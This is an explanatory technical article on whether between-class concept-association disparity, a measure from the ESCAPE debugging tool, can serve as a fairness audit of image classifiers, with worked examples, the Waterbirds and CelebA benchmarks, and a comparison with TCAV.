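# Comparing concept associations between classes as a fairness check on image classifiers

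## Concepts, classes and groups in an audit

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, called classes, such as "dog" and "cat" or "blond hair" and "not blond". Some classifiers work worse for some people than for others. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) notes that commercial systems that infer gender from a face did worse on women and on people with darker skin. The direct way to look for such bias is to count the classifier's mistakes separately for each group of people. A less direct way is to examine how the classifier represents images internally. An auditor picks a concept, which is a visual property that a person can name, such as "eyeglasses" or "grass", and measures how closely the classifier's internal representation of each image matches it. The auditor then adds up the results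 by class or by group and compares the totals.

One such comparison, between-class disparity, comes from a visual tool for debugging classifiers that Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) presented in *ESCAPE*. They aimed to trace systematic mistakes, such as a classifier taking cats on grass for dogs. Using between-class disparity as evidence that a classifier treats people unfairly goes beyond that aim, and whether this use is sound depends first on what the auditor compared.

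This approach suits images because their attributes aren't recorded in separate fields. A bank's table of loan applicants has a field for income and perhaps one for sex, but in a photograph "wears glasses" exists only as an arrangement of pixels. Tong and Kagal add that a bias may come from a property nobody thought to label, as when a model predicts "doctor" from a pair of glasses.

### From pixels to class scores

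A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process this grid in successive layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it. The numbers a layer computes for an image are the image's activations at that layer. The last layer gives one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the layers until the scores fit the labels on a large set of example images.

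Ahn and colleagues used ResNet50, a standard network whose layers form sixteen blocks, and took the activations at the fourteenth block. These activations represent each image as an 8 by 8 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, or 131,072 numbers in all. Put in a single list, the numbers are the image's coordinates as a point in a 131,072-dimensional space, called the activation space of that layer.

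It helps to split the network at the chosen layer into two functions, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) do in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. The first, *h*, turns an image into activations, and the second, *g*, turns activations into class scores. An association score measures how close an image lies to a concept and depends only on *h*. It therefore describes how the network represents the image before *g* converts that representation into class scores.

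How easily an audit can detect a concept can depend on the layer it examines. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well a simple linear rule could pick out various concepts at each layer of a network. Colours were easy to pick out at every depth, while objects and people became easier towards the end, which is a reason to look for "eyeglasses" in a late layer. But *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) traces misleading cues to the entire network, with early layers mostly encoding the cue and late layers mostly losing the features that should decide the class.

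### Concept vectors and cosine similarity

A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for a concept. To find one, Kim and colleagues run images that show the concept (striped things, for example) and a set of random images through the network, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the concept vector is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side. In one of their experiments, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.

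Some methods take less work. Wenkmann and Garreau subtract the average activation of the random images from the average activation of the concept images. Ahn and colleagues cut segments out of images, such as patches of lawn, and average the segments' activations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses no example images of the concept. Instead, it averages the representations of captions that mention the concept in CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. A linear map, fitted on training images, links that space to the activations of the classifier under study.

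All these recipes assume that networks represent concepts as directions, which Canizales and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis. The vector each recipe produces is specific to one layer of one network and to the examples or captions used to build it. An auditor who changes any of these gets a different vector, even if it is still labelled "eyeglasses".

With a concept vector *c* and an image's activations *a*, the usual association score is the cosine of the angle between them:

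cos(*a*, *c*) = (*a* · *c*) / (length of *a* × length of *c*)

The dot product *a* · *c* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the vector for "eyeglasses" is (4, 3), which has length 5. An image with activations (8, 6) points in the same direction. Its dot product with the concept is 32 + 18 = 50 and the product of the lengths is 5 × 10 = 50, so the cosine is 50/50 = 1. An image at (5, 0) has a cosine of 20/25 = 0.8. An image at (−3, 4) is at a right angle to the concept, so its cosine is 0. An image at (0, −2) is more than a right angle away from it and has a cosine of −6/10 = −0.6.

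The cosine depends only on direction, so an image at (0.8, 0.6) also scores 1, although its activations are a tenth as strong as those of the image at (8, 6). There is also no value above which a picture can be said to contain glasses. The cosine only ranks images, but the ranking can reveal something about the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, the top three showed women wearing neckties. ESCAPE refines the cosine before adding it up by class.

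### Three audit designs

In an audit, the word "women" can refer to a class that the classifier predicts, a group of people whose treatment the auditor wants to check, or a concept with its own vector, and the audit is different in each case.

Ahn and colleagues trained a classifier to label face photographs "female" or "male" and compared the two classes on concepts such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling". "Eyeglasses" was more strongly associated with the male class, and "smiling" with the female class. Because these classes are groups, the disparity between them is also a gap between groups. The auditor learns which visual cues set pictures of women apart from pictures of men inside the network.

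Such cues can have little to do with gender. For *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell the two gender labels apart in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random pair of images, one from each label, in the right order, so guessing would score 50%. A classifier given only the average red, green and blue values of each image scored 58.0% on COCO and 59.1% on OpenImages. One given only the background, with a rectangle covering the person, scored 70.8% and 63.0%. Meister and colleagues do not claim that such cues make classifiers perform worse for either group, and they note that the labels record gender as outside annotators perceived it.

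An auditor can compare groups within one class. For the class "doctor", the auditor might check whether "stethoscope" scores as high in the women's pictures as in the men's. This shows whether the network represents members of the same class differently depending on their group. Counting mistakes can miss such differences because two models with identical predictions may apply quite different criteria to groups, as the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes. The comparison requires a group label for every picture in the audit set, the images on which the auditor computes the scores. Tong and Kagal had to gather 200 pictures for each combination of occupation, gender and skin colour.

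A group, such as women, can also be the concept. The auditor builds a vector from pictures of women and measures its association with the class "doctor". Tong and Kagal would call that class biased towards men if the concept "men" scored far higher for it than the concept "women". Kim and colleagues used the same design to find an association between "female" and the class "apron". This shows whether the network associates a class with the appearance of a group. Much of the appeal is that the pictures in the audit set need no group labels. However, the results depend on the example pictures used to build the vector. Tong and Kagal warn that each concept is really several concepts, since pictures of men may also contain white shirts and office backgrounds.

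Results from one audit design do not carry over to another. Finding that a female/male classifier associates "eyeglasses" more strongly with "male" does not show whether a doctor/nurse classifier treats women doctors differently from men doctors, or whether it associates the class "doctor" more strongly with men.

A difference in concept association between classes bears on fairness only when people are involved, as the classes, as groups within a class or as the concept. In the cat and dog pictures that Ahn and colleagues used, "grass" was associated more strongly with dogs. That is worth fixing because the classifier gets cats on lawns wrong, but it doesn't disadvantage anyone for belonging to a group.

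### Spurious correlations and two benchmarks

The link between grass and dogs is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but does not define the class. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, treats an attribute *a* and a label *y* as correlated in the training data when P(*y* | *a*) ≠ P(*y*), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. If this were the only test, the shape of a handwritten 7 would be spurious evidence for the label "7". *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) separates attributes that define membership of a class from those that merely correlate with it. This distinction requires human judgement because counting images cannot establish it. *UNMASK* adds that a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with a label.

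Researchers study the problem on datasets where they know the spurious attribute in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built one of them, Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to name the kind of bird, and the background is the spurious attribute. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

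CelebA involves people. It holds about 200,000 celebrity faces from the internet with 40 labels each, which paid annotators supplied, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). In the usual task the class is "blond hair" and the spurious attribute is gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists how many images fall into each combination:

| Benchmark | Combination | Training images | Test images |
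|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 180 |

Researchers working on these benchmarks call each combination a "group". The word has a wider meaning here than in a fairness audit, where a group is a set of people the audit is meant to protect. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, count landbirds on water as a group.

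The misleading correlations in the two datasets differ. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds make up 23% of all images, 85% of those with a water background and under 2% of those with a land background, so either background is a good guide to the class. In the CelebA training set, 15% of faces are blond, with a share of 24% among women and 2% among men. Knowing that a person is a woman therefore helps little in predicting hair colour, but guessing "not blond" for a man is nearly always right, and blond men are the group it misclassifies.

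Sagawa and colleagues found that a network with standard training classified 94.8% of CelebA test images correctly on average, but only 41.1% in its worst combination of class and group, which matches 74 correct answers out of the 180 blond men. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-combination accuracy was 60.0%. Special training methods have since narrowed these gaps considerably, and new work such as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) still uses both benchmarks. The small number of blond men limits what CelebA can show. With 180 images, chance alone can move an accuracy near 41% by about seven percentage points in either direction, and a concept score for blond men relies on the same images.

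### Outcome fairness

A classifier is fair in its outcomes when its error rates are equal across groups, a condition usually called equalized odds (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). For the class "doctor", this means that it recognises women and men who are doctors at the same rate, and that it mistakes women and men who are not doctors for doctors at the same rate.

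This definition doesn't involve concepts, so an auditor can check it using only predictions, true labels and group labels, as Tong and Kagal did for their doctor/nurse classifiers. After training on pictures in which every doctor was a man and every nurse a woman, the classifier recognised 81.0% of male doctors and 62.8% of female doctors. It misclassified 43.0% of male nurses as doctors, compared with 22.5% of female nurses. When men and women were equally common in both occupations, it recognised 79.4% of male doctors and 82.2% of female doctors.

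## How the between-class disparity score is computed

Ahn and colleagues compute between-class disparity from the training images of two classes, the trained network's activations for those images, and a user-defined list of concepts. Unlike a comparison of error rates, the computation uses no predictions or group labels. They convert the activations into cosines, rank the cosines, convert the ranks into one score per image, and add up the scores for each class.

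### Concept vectors and alignment

A user of ESCAPE picks two classes that the classifier confuses, such as cats and dogs. The tool cuts images into segments and plots them with similar segments near each other. Clicking on a patch of lawn also selects the ten nearest segments. The user removes any that don't belong and names the set "grass". The concept vector is the mean activation of the remaining segments.

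Cosines between this vector and the raw activations of the images separate concepts poorly. Segments and whole images lie far apart in activation space, so different concepts can have almost the same cosine with a given image. Suppose a layer has two activations, each with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 over the images. The vector for "grass" is (11, 9) and the vector for "cage" is (9, 11). An image at (12, 9) has a cosine of 0.999 with "grass" and 0.971 with "cage", even though it differs from the average image in the direction of "grass" and away from "cage".

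To correct this, Ahn and colleagues subtract each activation's average and divide by its standard deviation, both computed over the images. They use the same averages and standard deviations for the segments. In the example, the image becomes (1, −0.5), "grass" becomes (0.5, −0.5) and "cage" becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The image's cosine is now 0.949 with "grass" and −0.949 with "cage".

After this alignment, the cosine measures an image relative to the average image in the set. A face scores above zero for "eyeglasses" if its activations differ from the average in roughly the same direction as those of the eyeglasses segments. If most people in the set wear glasses, the average already reflects that. Adding or removing images shifts the average, which changes the cosine of every other image.

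### The raw and the exclusive ranking

Suppose the training set has only four images and the user has listed three concepts. The aligned cosines are:

| Image | Grass | Cage | Red object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dog 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cat 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cat 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Sorting the images by their cosine with "grass" gives the raw ranking Dog 1, Dog 2, Cat 1, Cat 2.

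The exclusive ranking takes into account how far "grass" stands out from the other concepts in the same image. For each image, Ahn and colleagues standardise the cosines by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The cosines of Dog 1 average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.216, so its standardised score for "grass" is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.216 = 1.39. Dog 2 gets 1.22, Cat 1 gets 1.41 and Cat 2 gets −0.93. The procedure then keeps only the top concept of each image, which is "cage" for Cat 2 and "grass" for the other three. It groups the images by top concept and sorts each group "in the order of associations". If that means the standardised scores, which seems the natural reading, the exclusive ranking for "grass" is Cat 1, Dog 1, Dog 2, with Cat 2 left out. Cat 1 comes first because no other concept in its image has a cosine close to that of "grass".

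Standardising can't change which concept scores highest for an image, because it shifts and scales all of that image's cosines together. It can change only the order of the images within a group, and only if the user has listed at least three concepts. With two concepts, every image's standardised scores are +1 and −1, whatever its cosines, so all the images in a group tie.

### The combined score

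Ahn and colleagues merge the two rankings with a formula called FREX, short for frequency and exclusivity. Airoldi and Bischof (2012), in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency and exclusivity*, used it to pick words that summarize a topic in a body of text. A good summary word is frequent in the topic and rarer in other topics. This excludes "the", which is frequent everywhere, and a misspelling that occurs once, which may be exclusive to the topic but is hardly frequent. ESCAPE applies the formula to images instead of words and concepts instead of topics, and uses the raw ranking in place of frequency.

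The formula first converts each image's place in a ranking into a distribution value, the share of images in that ranking that score no higher than it does. The top image has a value of 1 and an image halfway down has about 0.5. (Anyone reimplementing the measure has to number the ranks upwards, from weakest to strongest, or the formula will reward the images that match the concept least.) With *E*ₑₓ as the value in the exclusive ranking and *E*ᵣₐw as the value in the raw ranking, the combined score is

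combined score = 1 / ( *w* / *E*ₑₓ + (1 − *w*) / *E*ᵣₐw )

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which *w* is the weight on exclusivity. Ahn and colleagues set *w* to 0.2 without explaining the choice. Airoldi and Bischof used 0.5 as their default.

For an image with an exclusive value of 0.5 and a raw value of 0.9, the score is 1 / (0.2/0.5 + 0.8/0.9) = 1 / 1.289 = 0.776. Swapping the two values gives 1 / (0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.5) = 1 / 1.822 = 0.549, so the raw ranking affects the score more. At the default weight of 0.5, both images would score 0.643.

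Airoldi and Bischof chose a harmonic mean so that a high rank on one measure would not make up for a low rank on the other. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so exclusivity strongly affects the score even with a weight of 0.2. An image with a raw value of 0.9 and an exclusive value of 0.02 scores 0.092, where an ordinary weighted average would give it 0.724. With this weight, the combined score cannot exceed five times the exclusive value.

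In the four-image example, Dog 1 has an exclusive value of 2/3 and a raw value of 1, which give a score of 0.909. Dog 2, with 1/3 and 0.75, scores 0.600. Cat 1, with 1 and 0.5, scores 0.556. Cat 2 has a raw value of 0.25 but no exclusive value, and its score can count as 0 for now.

### Adding up by class

The disparity for a concept is the sum of the combined scores over one class minus the sum over the other:

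disparity = Σ (combined scores in the positive class) − Σ (combined scores in the negative class)

"Positive" and "negative" are only labels, and swapping them reverses the sign of the disparity. With dogs as the positive class, the disparity for "grass" in the example is 0.909 + 0.600 − 0.556 = +0.95. Ahn and colleagues call a concept biased towards the positive class if its disparity is above zero and towards the negative class otherwise. They set no threshold and run no significance test, so every concept on the list counts as biased towards one of the classes.

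The formula sums the scores instead of averaging them, so the result depends on how many images each class has. If 1,000 images in one class have an average score of 0.4 and 500 images in the other have an average of 0.6, the sums are 400 and 300. The disparity is then +100, and the concept appears more strongly associated with the larger class. Subtracting the averages would instead give −0.2, because images in the smaller class match the concept better on average.

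Real datasets are uneven enough for this to matter. The full CelebA training set has 94,509 pictures of women and 68,261 of men, so a concept with an average score of 0.5 for both would have a disparity of 13,124 towards women. The classes in the usual CelebA task are even less balanced, with 24,267 blond faces and 138,503 others. A perfect vector for "blond hair" would rank every blond face above every other face. Adding up only the raw distribution values would give about 22,500 for the blond faces and 58,900 for the rest, so the concept "blond hair" would lean towards the class "not blond".

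Ahn and colleagues do not report how many images of each class went into their sums, so nobody can tell how much of a disparity comes from class size. They used two versions of their cat and dog data, an original with 2,600 images and a skewed one that they made by deleting pictures. For instance, they removed pictures of cats on grass to strengthen the link between grass and dogs. This reduces both the number of cats and the average amount of grass in the remaining cat pictures, and both changes push the disparity for "grass" towards dogs. Deleting pictures of dogs in cages shrinks the dog class, which pushes disparities towards cats.

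Dividing each sum by the number of images in its class removes this problem. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) uses averages in a related comparison of how closely CLIP-like models match statements about occupations to photographs of faces. Its bias score for a statement is the average cosine with men's faces minus the average cosine with women's faces. The study also gives bootstrap confidence intervals, which show how much a gap would vary if the faces were redrawn at random from the same collection. An auditor using ESCAPE's score could adopt both the averaging and the intervals without changing the earlier steps.

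### What the ranks discard

Ranks put the raw and the exclusive association on a common scale from 0 to 1 and stop a few extreme images from dominating a total. But they record only the order of the images. Four images with cosines of 0.90, 0.89, 0.12 and 0.11 get the same raw distribution values as four with cosines of 0.514, 0.513, 0.512 and 0.511, although two images in the first set match the concept and two don't, while the network hardly distinguishes between the four in the second. If the two best images in each set are dogs, both sets contribute the same raw values to the disparity.

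Every concept gets a full set of ranks, from the lowest value up to 1, even if it appears in none of the images. The raw values therefore average about one half for every concept, so they can't show that a network represents "eyeglasses" more strongly than "hat" overall. Similarly, the exclusive ranking gives every image a top concept, even an image with cosines of −0.30, −0.35 and −0.40, which matches none of the three concepts.

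The difference between the two classes' average raw ranks has a simple interpretation. Let *P* be the probability that a random image from class A has a higher cosine than a random image from class B. If the classes have *n* and *m* images and no two images tie, the average rank is (*n* + 1)/2 + *mP* in class A and (*m* + 1)/2 + *n*(1 − *P*) in class B. The difference is (*n* + *m*)(*P* − ½). Dividing by the *n* + *m* images in the ranking leaves *P* − ½, which doesn't depend on the class sizes. In the four-image example, both dogs have higher cosines with "grass" than both cats, so *P* is 1, and the average raw values of 0.875 and 0.375 differ by ½. Meister and colleagues used the same probability to score how well their classifiers distinguished the two gender labels. The interpretation doesn't hold for the exclusive ranking, which also depends on the other concepts on the list.

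### Other concepts on the list

Suppose the user in the four-image example adds a fourth concept, "person", and both dog images also show the dog's owner. The cosines with "person" are 0.70 for Dog 1, 0.60 for Dog 2, 0.10 for Cat 1 and 0.20 for Cat 2. "Person" is now the top concept for both dogs, and only Cat 1 remains in the exclusive ranking for "grass". The disparity for "grass" falls from +0.95 to −0.56, which means the concept is now associated more with cats than with dogs, even though the network, the images and the vector for "grass" have not changed.

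That result assumes that an image scores 0 for a concept that isn't its top one. Ahn and colleagues do not say what happens to such images. A score of 0 is what the formula approaches as the exclusive value shrinks towards 0, and leaving the images out of the sums has the same effect. Another possibility is to score them on the raw ranking alone. In the example, this choice decides whether adding "person" reverses the sign:

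| Concepts on the list | Disparity if other images score 0 | Disparity if other images keep their raw value |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, cage, red object | +0.95 | +0.70 |
| Grass, cage, red object, person | −0.56 | +0.94 |

ESCAPE may score only some of the images. In a session where two experts worked with the skewed cat and dog data, the tool offered at most 413 images associated with "grass" for correction, far fewer than the original dataset contains. However, a cut-off elsewhere in the software could also explain that number.

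If the other images do score 0, the exclusive ranking determines which images contribute to the disparity despite its small weight, and the disparity is close to a count of the images in each class that have "grass" as their top concept. The text method has no such cutoff. Airoldi and Bischof define a word's exclusivity as its rate of use in one topic divided by the sum of its rates across a set of comparison topics, so every word has a value for every topic. Their measure also depends on the comparison set, but they choose that set deliberately, usually from closely related topics, whereas a list in ESCAPE grows as users explore. The list in the expert session included concepts that the software had detected, some that the experts had made up and others that a researcher had added.

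This matters for the result that bears most directly on people, which is that "smiling" leans towards the female class and "eyeglasses" towards the male class. The face photographs came from CelebAMask-HQ, and the listed concepts were "smiling", "not smiling", "eyeglasses", "wearing hat" and "blond hair". A face can show several of these but has only one top concept. A smiling woman with glasses is therefore left out of the exclusive ranking for "eyeglasses" if "smiling" ranks first. If women smile more often in these photographs, that alone could make "eyeglasses" lean towards men, even if just as many women wear glasses. The "eyeglasses" result may therefore follow partly from the "smiling" result, which an auditor could check by recomputing the disparity for "eyeglasses" without "smiling" on the list.

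### Dependence on the pair of classes

A concept's disparity can change with the pair of classes being compared. Using Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes, Ahn and colleagues compared aeroplanes with birds on five concepts: "grass", "sky", "cloud", "straight" and "red and blue stripe". All except "grass" were more strongly associated with aeroplanes than with birds. The images that best matched "red and blue stripe" showed aeroplanes with red and blue markings. When the researchers compared aeroplanes with trains, "red and blue stripe" was more strongly associated with trains, and the best matches were mostly close-ups of brightly painted trains.

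This can happen if trains match the stripes best, aeroplanes less well and birds least. Saying that "aeroplanes are associated with red and blue stripes" is therefore incomplete without naming the class they are compared with. Similarly, in an audit of occupations, "eyeglasses" might be associated more with doctors than with nurses, but less with doctors than with professors.

Pairwise results can order the classes inconsistently. If ESCAPE ranks only the images of the selected pair, as its pairwise displays suggest, then an image's score depends on which class its own is compared with. For example, suppose three images in each class have cosines with some concept of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in class A, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 in class B, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in class C. If we rank the images two classes at a time and add up each class's raw rank values, the concept is more strongly associated with A than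 with B, with B than with C, and with C than with A.

Comparing one class with all the others combined would avoid choosing a pair, but it would make the class-size problem much worse. With 20 classes of equal size, the others combined have 19 times as many images, so a concept would lean towards the single class only if its average score were more than 19 times higher there than in the others.

### The test against raw cosines

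Ahn and colleagues trained all their classifiers from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used its fourteenth block throughout. They compared the combined score with the raw cosine in a retrieval test across four settings: the two versions of the cat and dog data, Pascal VOC and CelebAMask-HQ. For each concept, they ranked the misclassified images by each score and measured the share of the top five and top ten that showed the concept. They report that the combined score "overall outperformed" the raw cosine.

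This supports using the score to find examples of a concept, which the tool's users spend much of their time doing, but it is weaker support for the disparity. The test covers at most the top ten images, while the disparity adds up scores across two whole classes, so the many images in the middle of the ranking can outweigh the few at the top. The test also uses misclassified images rather than the training images used for the disparity. With five images per list, one image changes the result by 20 percentage points.

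The skewed cat and dog data offer a more direct check, since Ahn and colleagues planted the correlations. They tied "grass", "person" and "jean/skyblue" to dogs, and "cage" and "red/pink objects" to cats. In the expert session, "grass" leaned towards dogs as intended. The correct sign shows that the measure can detect a strong planted correlation, but not how often the score would lean towards a class when there was no correlation. An auditor would need to know that before treating a disparity as evidence against a classifier.

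### A debugging tool and its later relatives

ESCAPE is a debugging tool, so it plots the disparity against a separate measure of how strongly each concept influences the classifier's mistakes, which helps users spot concepts worth correcting. When Ahn and colleagues write that a concept is "biased" towards a class, they mean that its disparity has a certain sign, not that the classifier treats anyone unfairly.

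CelebAMask-HQ is the only dataset in the researchers' experiments whose classes are groups of people. The researchers show examples of women whom the classifier took for men, including women with glasses, women with hats and women who aren't smiling, and remark that such a classifier can affect subgroups with certain attributes. The examples are consistent with the network having learned to treat glasses as a male cue, but without error rates a reader can't tell whether it misclassifies women with glasses more often than women without.

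Other researchers do not appear to have adopted the formula for either debugging or fairness. The lead developer's dissertation, *Countering Algorithmic Bias and Stereotypes with Human-centric Interactive Systems and Data-driven Approaches* (Ahn, 2025), concerns bias, but it studies recommender systems and develops a different measure for them.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the most similar later comparison, using the same kind of pictures. It breaks CLIP's representation of an image into many separate features, some of which match concepts such as "bearded", "blondes" and "glasses". For CelebA faces, it plots how strongly each concept is present in the images a classifier labels female and in those it labels male. "Bearded" went with the male label, "blondes" with the female label and "glasses" moderately with the male label, in line with the result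 from ESCAPE. Plotting the full distributions preserves differences in strength that are lost in ranks, and a larger class doesn't skew the comparison. But the study groups faces by the classifier's prediction, so a woman whom the classifier mistakes for a man because of her glasses is counted as male, which strengthens the measured link between glasses and men.

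## Being associated with a concept and relying on it

Association scores depend only on how a network represents images, so replacing *g*, the layers that turn activations into class scores, with any other function would not change them. A classifier can therefore show a large disparity for "eyeglasses" even if adding glasses to a picture or removing them never changes its decisions.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept for its predictions. A network encodes "eyeglasses" at a layer if a linear classifier can tell the layer's activations for pictures of eyeglasses from those for other pictures, and the linear classifier's accuracy measures how well the concept is encoded. A network uses, or relies on, "eyeglasses" to the extent that its output would change if the glasses in the image changed. Disparity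 describes encoding, since it compares how closely the activations of two classes match the concept.

Networks often encode more information than their task requires. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found substantial information about patients' age, race and sex in the penultimate layer of networks that detect disease. It also noted that such a network may not use this information for its predictions.

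How well a network encodes a concept is also a poor guide to how much it relies on that concept. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed the directions for age and sex from networks' activations for retinal photographs, then retrained a simple glaucoma classifier on what was left. Sharma measured the loss in AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. On a dataset of 420 eyes, the loss was 0.090 for DINOv2, a general-purpose network, and 0.057 for RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. DINOv2 encoded age less well, so an auditor who looked only at encoding would have expected the opposite order. The confidence intervals overlap, however, so the observed order could be due to chance.

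### A gap without an effect, and an effect without a gap

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of a layer's two activations, where a positive score means "doctor" and a negative score means "nurse". The concept vector for "eyeglasses" is (1, 0), so moving an image's activations one unit along it changes the score by the first weight. The table shows two such classifiers with four images each.

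| Classifier | Image | Activations | Cosine with "eyeglasses" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weights (0, 1) | Doctor 1 | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 3 |
| A | Doctor 2 | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 4 |
| A | Nurse 1 | (−4, −3) | −0.8 | −3 |
| A | Nurse 2 | (−3, −4) | −0.6 | −4 |
| B, weights (2, 1) | Doctor 1 | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 10 |
| B | Doctor 2 | (−3, 4) | −0.6 | −2 |
| B | Nurse 1 | (3, −4) | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | Nurse 2 | (−3, −4) | −0.6 | −10 |

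In classifier A, the average cosine is 0.7 for doctors and −0.7 for nurses, so "eyeglasses" is much more strongly associated with doctors. But the first weight is 0, so adding or removing glasses along this direction doesn't change the output. The classifier labels all four images correctly using only the second activation.

In classifier B, doctors and nurses have the same two cosines, so the disparity is 0. But each unit of "eyeglasses" raises the score by 2, enough to decide half of the cases. The classifier labels the doctor without glasses a nurse and the nurse with glasses a doctor.

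Both situations can arise in practice. A pretrained network like the one in ESCAPE may have activations that respond to glasses whatever the later task is, and further training can give that response little or no weight. Classifier B could have been trained on pictures in which most doctors wore glasses and then audited on pictures in which they don't. ESCAPE computes its disparity on the training images, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, suppose one activation is higher for doctors and also higher in bright pictures, while another responds only to brightness. Subtracting the second from the first gives a cleaner signal, so training will put a weight on brightness even if both classes are equally bright.

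The absence of a gap between groups is no more reassuring. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) points out that a model whose representations do not differ between groups may still take demographic attributes into account, and may even have to. For example, to cancel the visible effects of sex on an X-ray, a network would probably have to detect sex in an earlier layer.

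### How TCAV measures sensitivity

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", to measure use. They take the concept vector *c* from their linear classifier and scale it to length 1. For each image *x*, they then calculate how fast the score of class *k* rises as the activations move a tiny distance *ε* along *c*:

*S*(*x*) = lim [ *g*ₖ(*h*(*x*) + *εc*) − *g*ₖ(*h*(*x*)) ] / *ε* = ∇*g*ₖ(*h*(*x*)) · *c*, as *ε* → 0

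The gradient ∇*g*ₖ lists how fast the class score rises with each activation, and its dot product with *c* is the image's sensitivity score. In the examples above, this score is 0 for every image in classifier A and 2 for every image in classifier B.

The TCAV score of a class for a concept is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity to that concept. If 80 of 100 zebra images have a positive sensitivity to "striped", the TCAV score is 0.8. A TCAV score near 1 means that moving towards the concept almost always raises the class score, and one near 0.5 means that doing so has no consistent effect.

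Any set of images, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, halving the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of a public network, this test filtered out a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

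The test measures the direction of an effect, not its size. A class gets a TCAV score of 1 whether its images all have a sensitivity of 0.001 or all have a sensitivity of 5. As Schnoor and colleagues note, the score also treats a sensitivity of zero like a negative one. With the exact vector (1, 0), classifier A has a TCAV score of 0 for "eyeglasses", the same as a classifier that counts glasses strongly against "doctor". In a real audit, the estimated vector would be slightly off, say (0.99, 0.1) in one run and (0.99, −0.1) in the next. The TCAV score would jump between 1 and 0, and its average over many runs would be near 0.5. An auditor can avoid much of this confusion by reporting the average sensitivity alongside the TCAV score.

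Even sensitivity only approximates reliance, because it measures the effect of a tiny step in activation space, while adding glasses to a person in a picture is a large change that may also move the activations in other directions.

### Layers that feed a linear output

In the doctor and nurse examples, every image had the same sensitivity score because the output was linear. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general. If the score of class *k* is *g*ₖ(*a*) = *w*ₖ · *a* + *b*ₖ, its gradient is *w*ₖ everywhere, so the sensitivity is *w*ₖ · *c* for every image. The TCAV score is then 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise, whatever images the auditor uses. The class scores are usually linear in the activations of the average-pooling layer near the end of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet networks, because only a linear layer comes after it.

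If only linear steps follow the chosen layer, two groups within a class always get the same TCAV score. For example, if an auditor compares women doctors with men doctors on "stethoscope", both groups score 1 or both score 0, so the auditor learns nothing about the groups from finding "no difference in reliance". The scores can differ only if the effect of the concept depends on what else is in the image, which requires a nonlinear step after the layer.

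A classifier might compute its "doctor" score as max(0, *a*₁ + *a*₂), where the first activation responds to glasses and the second is higher for men. A man with activations (1, 2) has a score of 3, and a small increase in the first activation raises it by the same amount, so his sensitivity is 1. A woman with activations (1, −3) has a score of 0, and the same increase leaves it at 0, so her sensitivity is 0. If all men and women in the class resembled these two, the TCAV score would be 1 for men and 0 for women, and glasses would raise the "doctor" score only for men.

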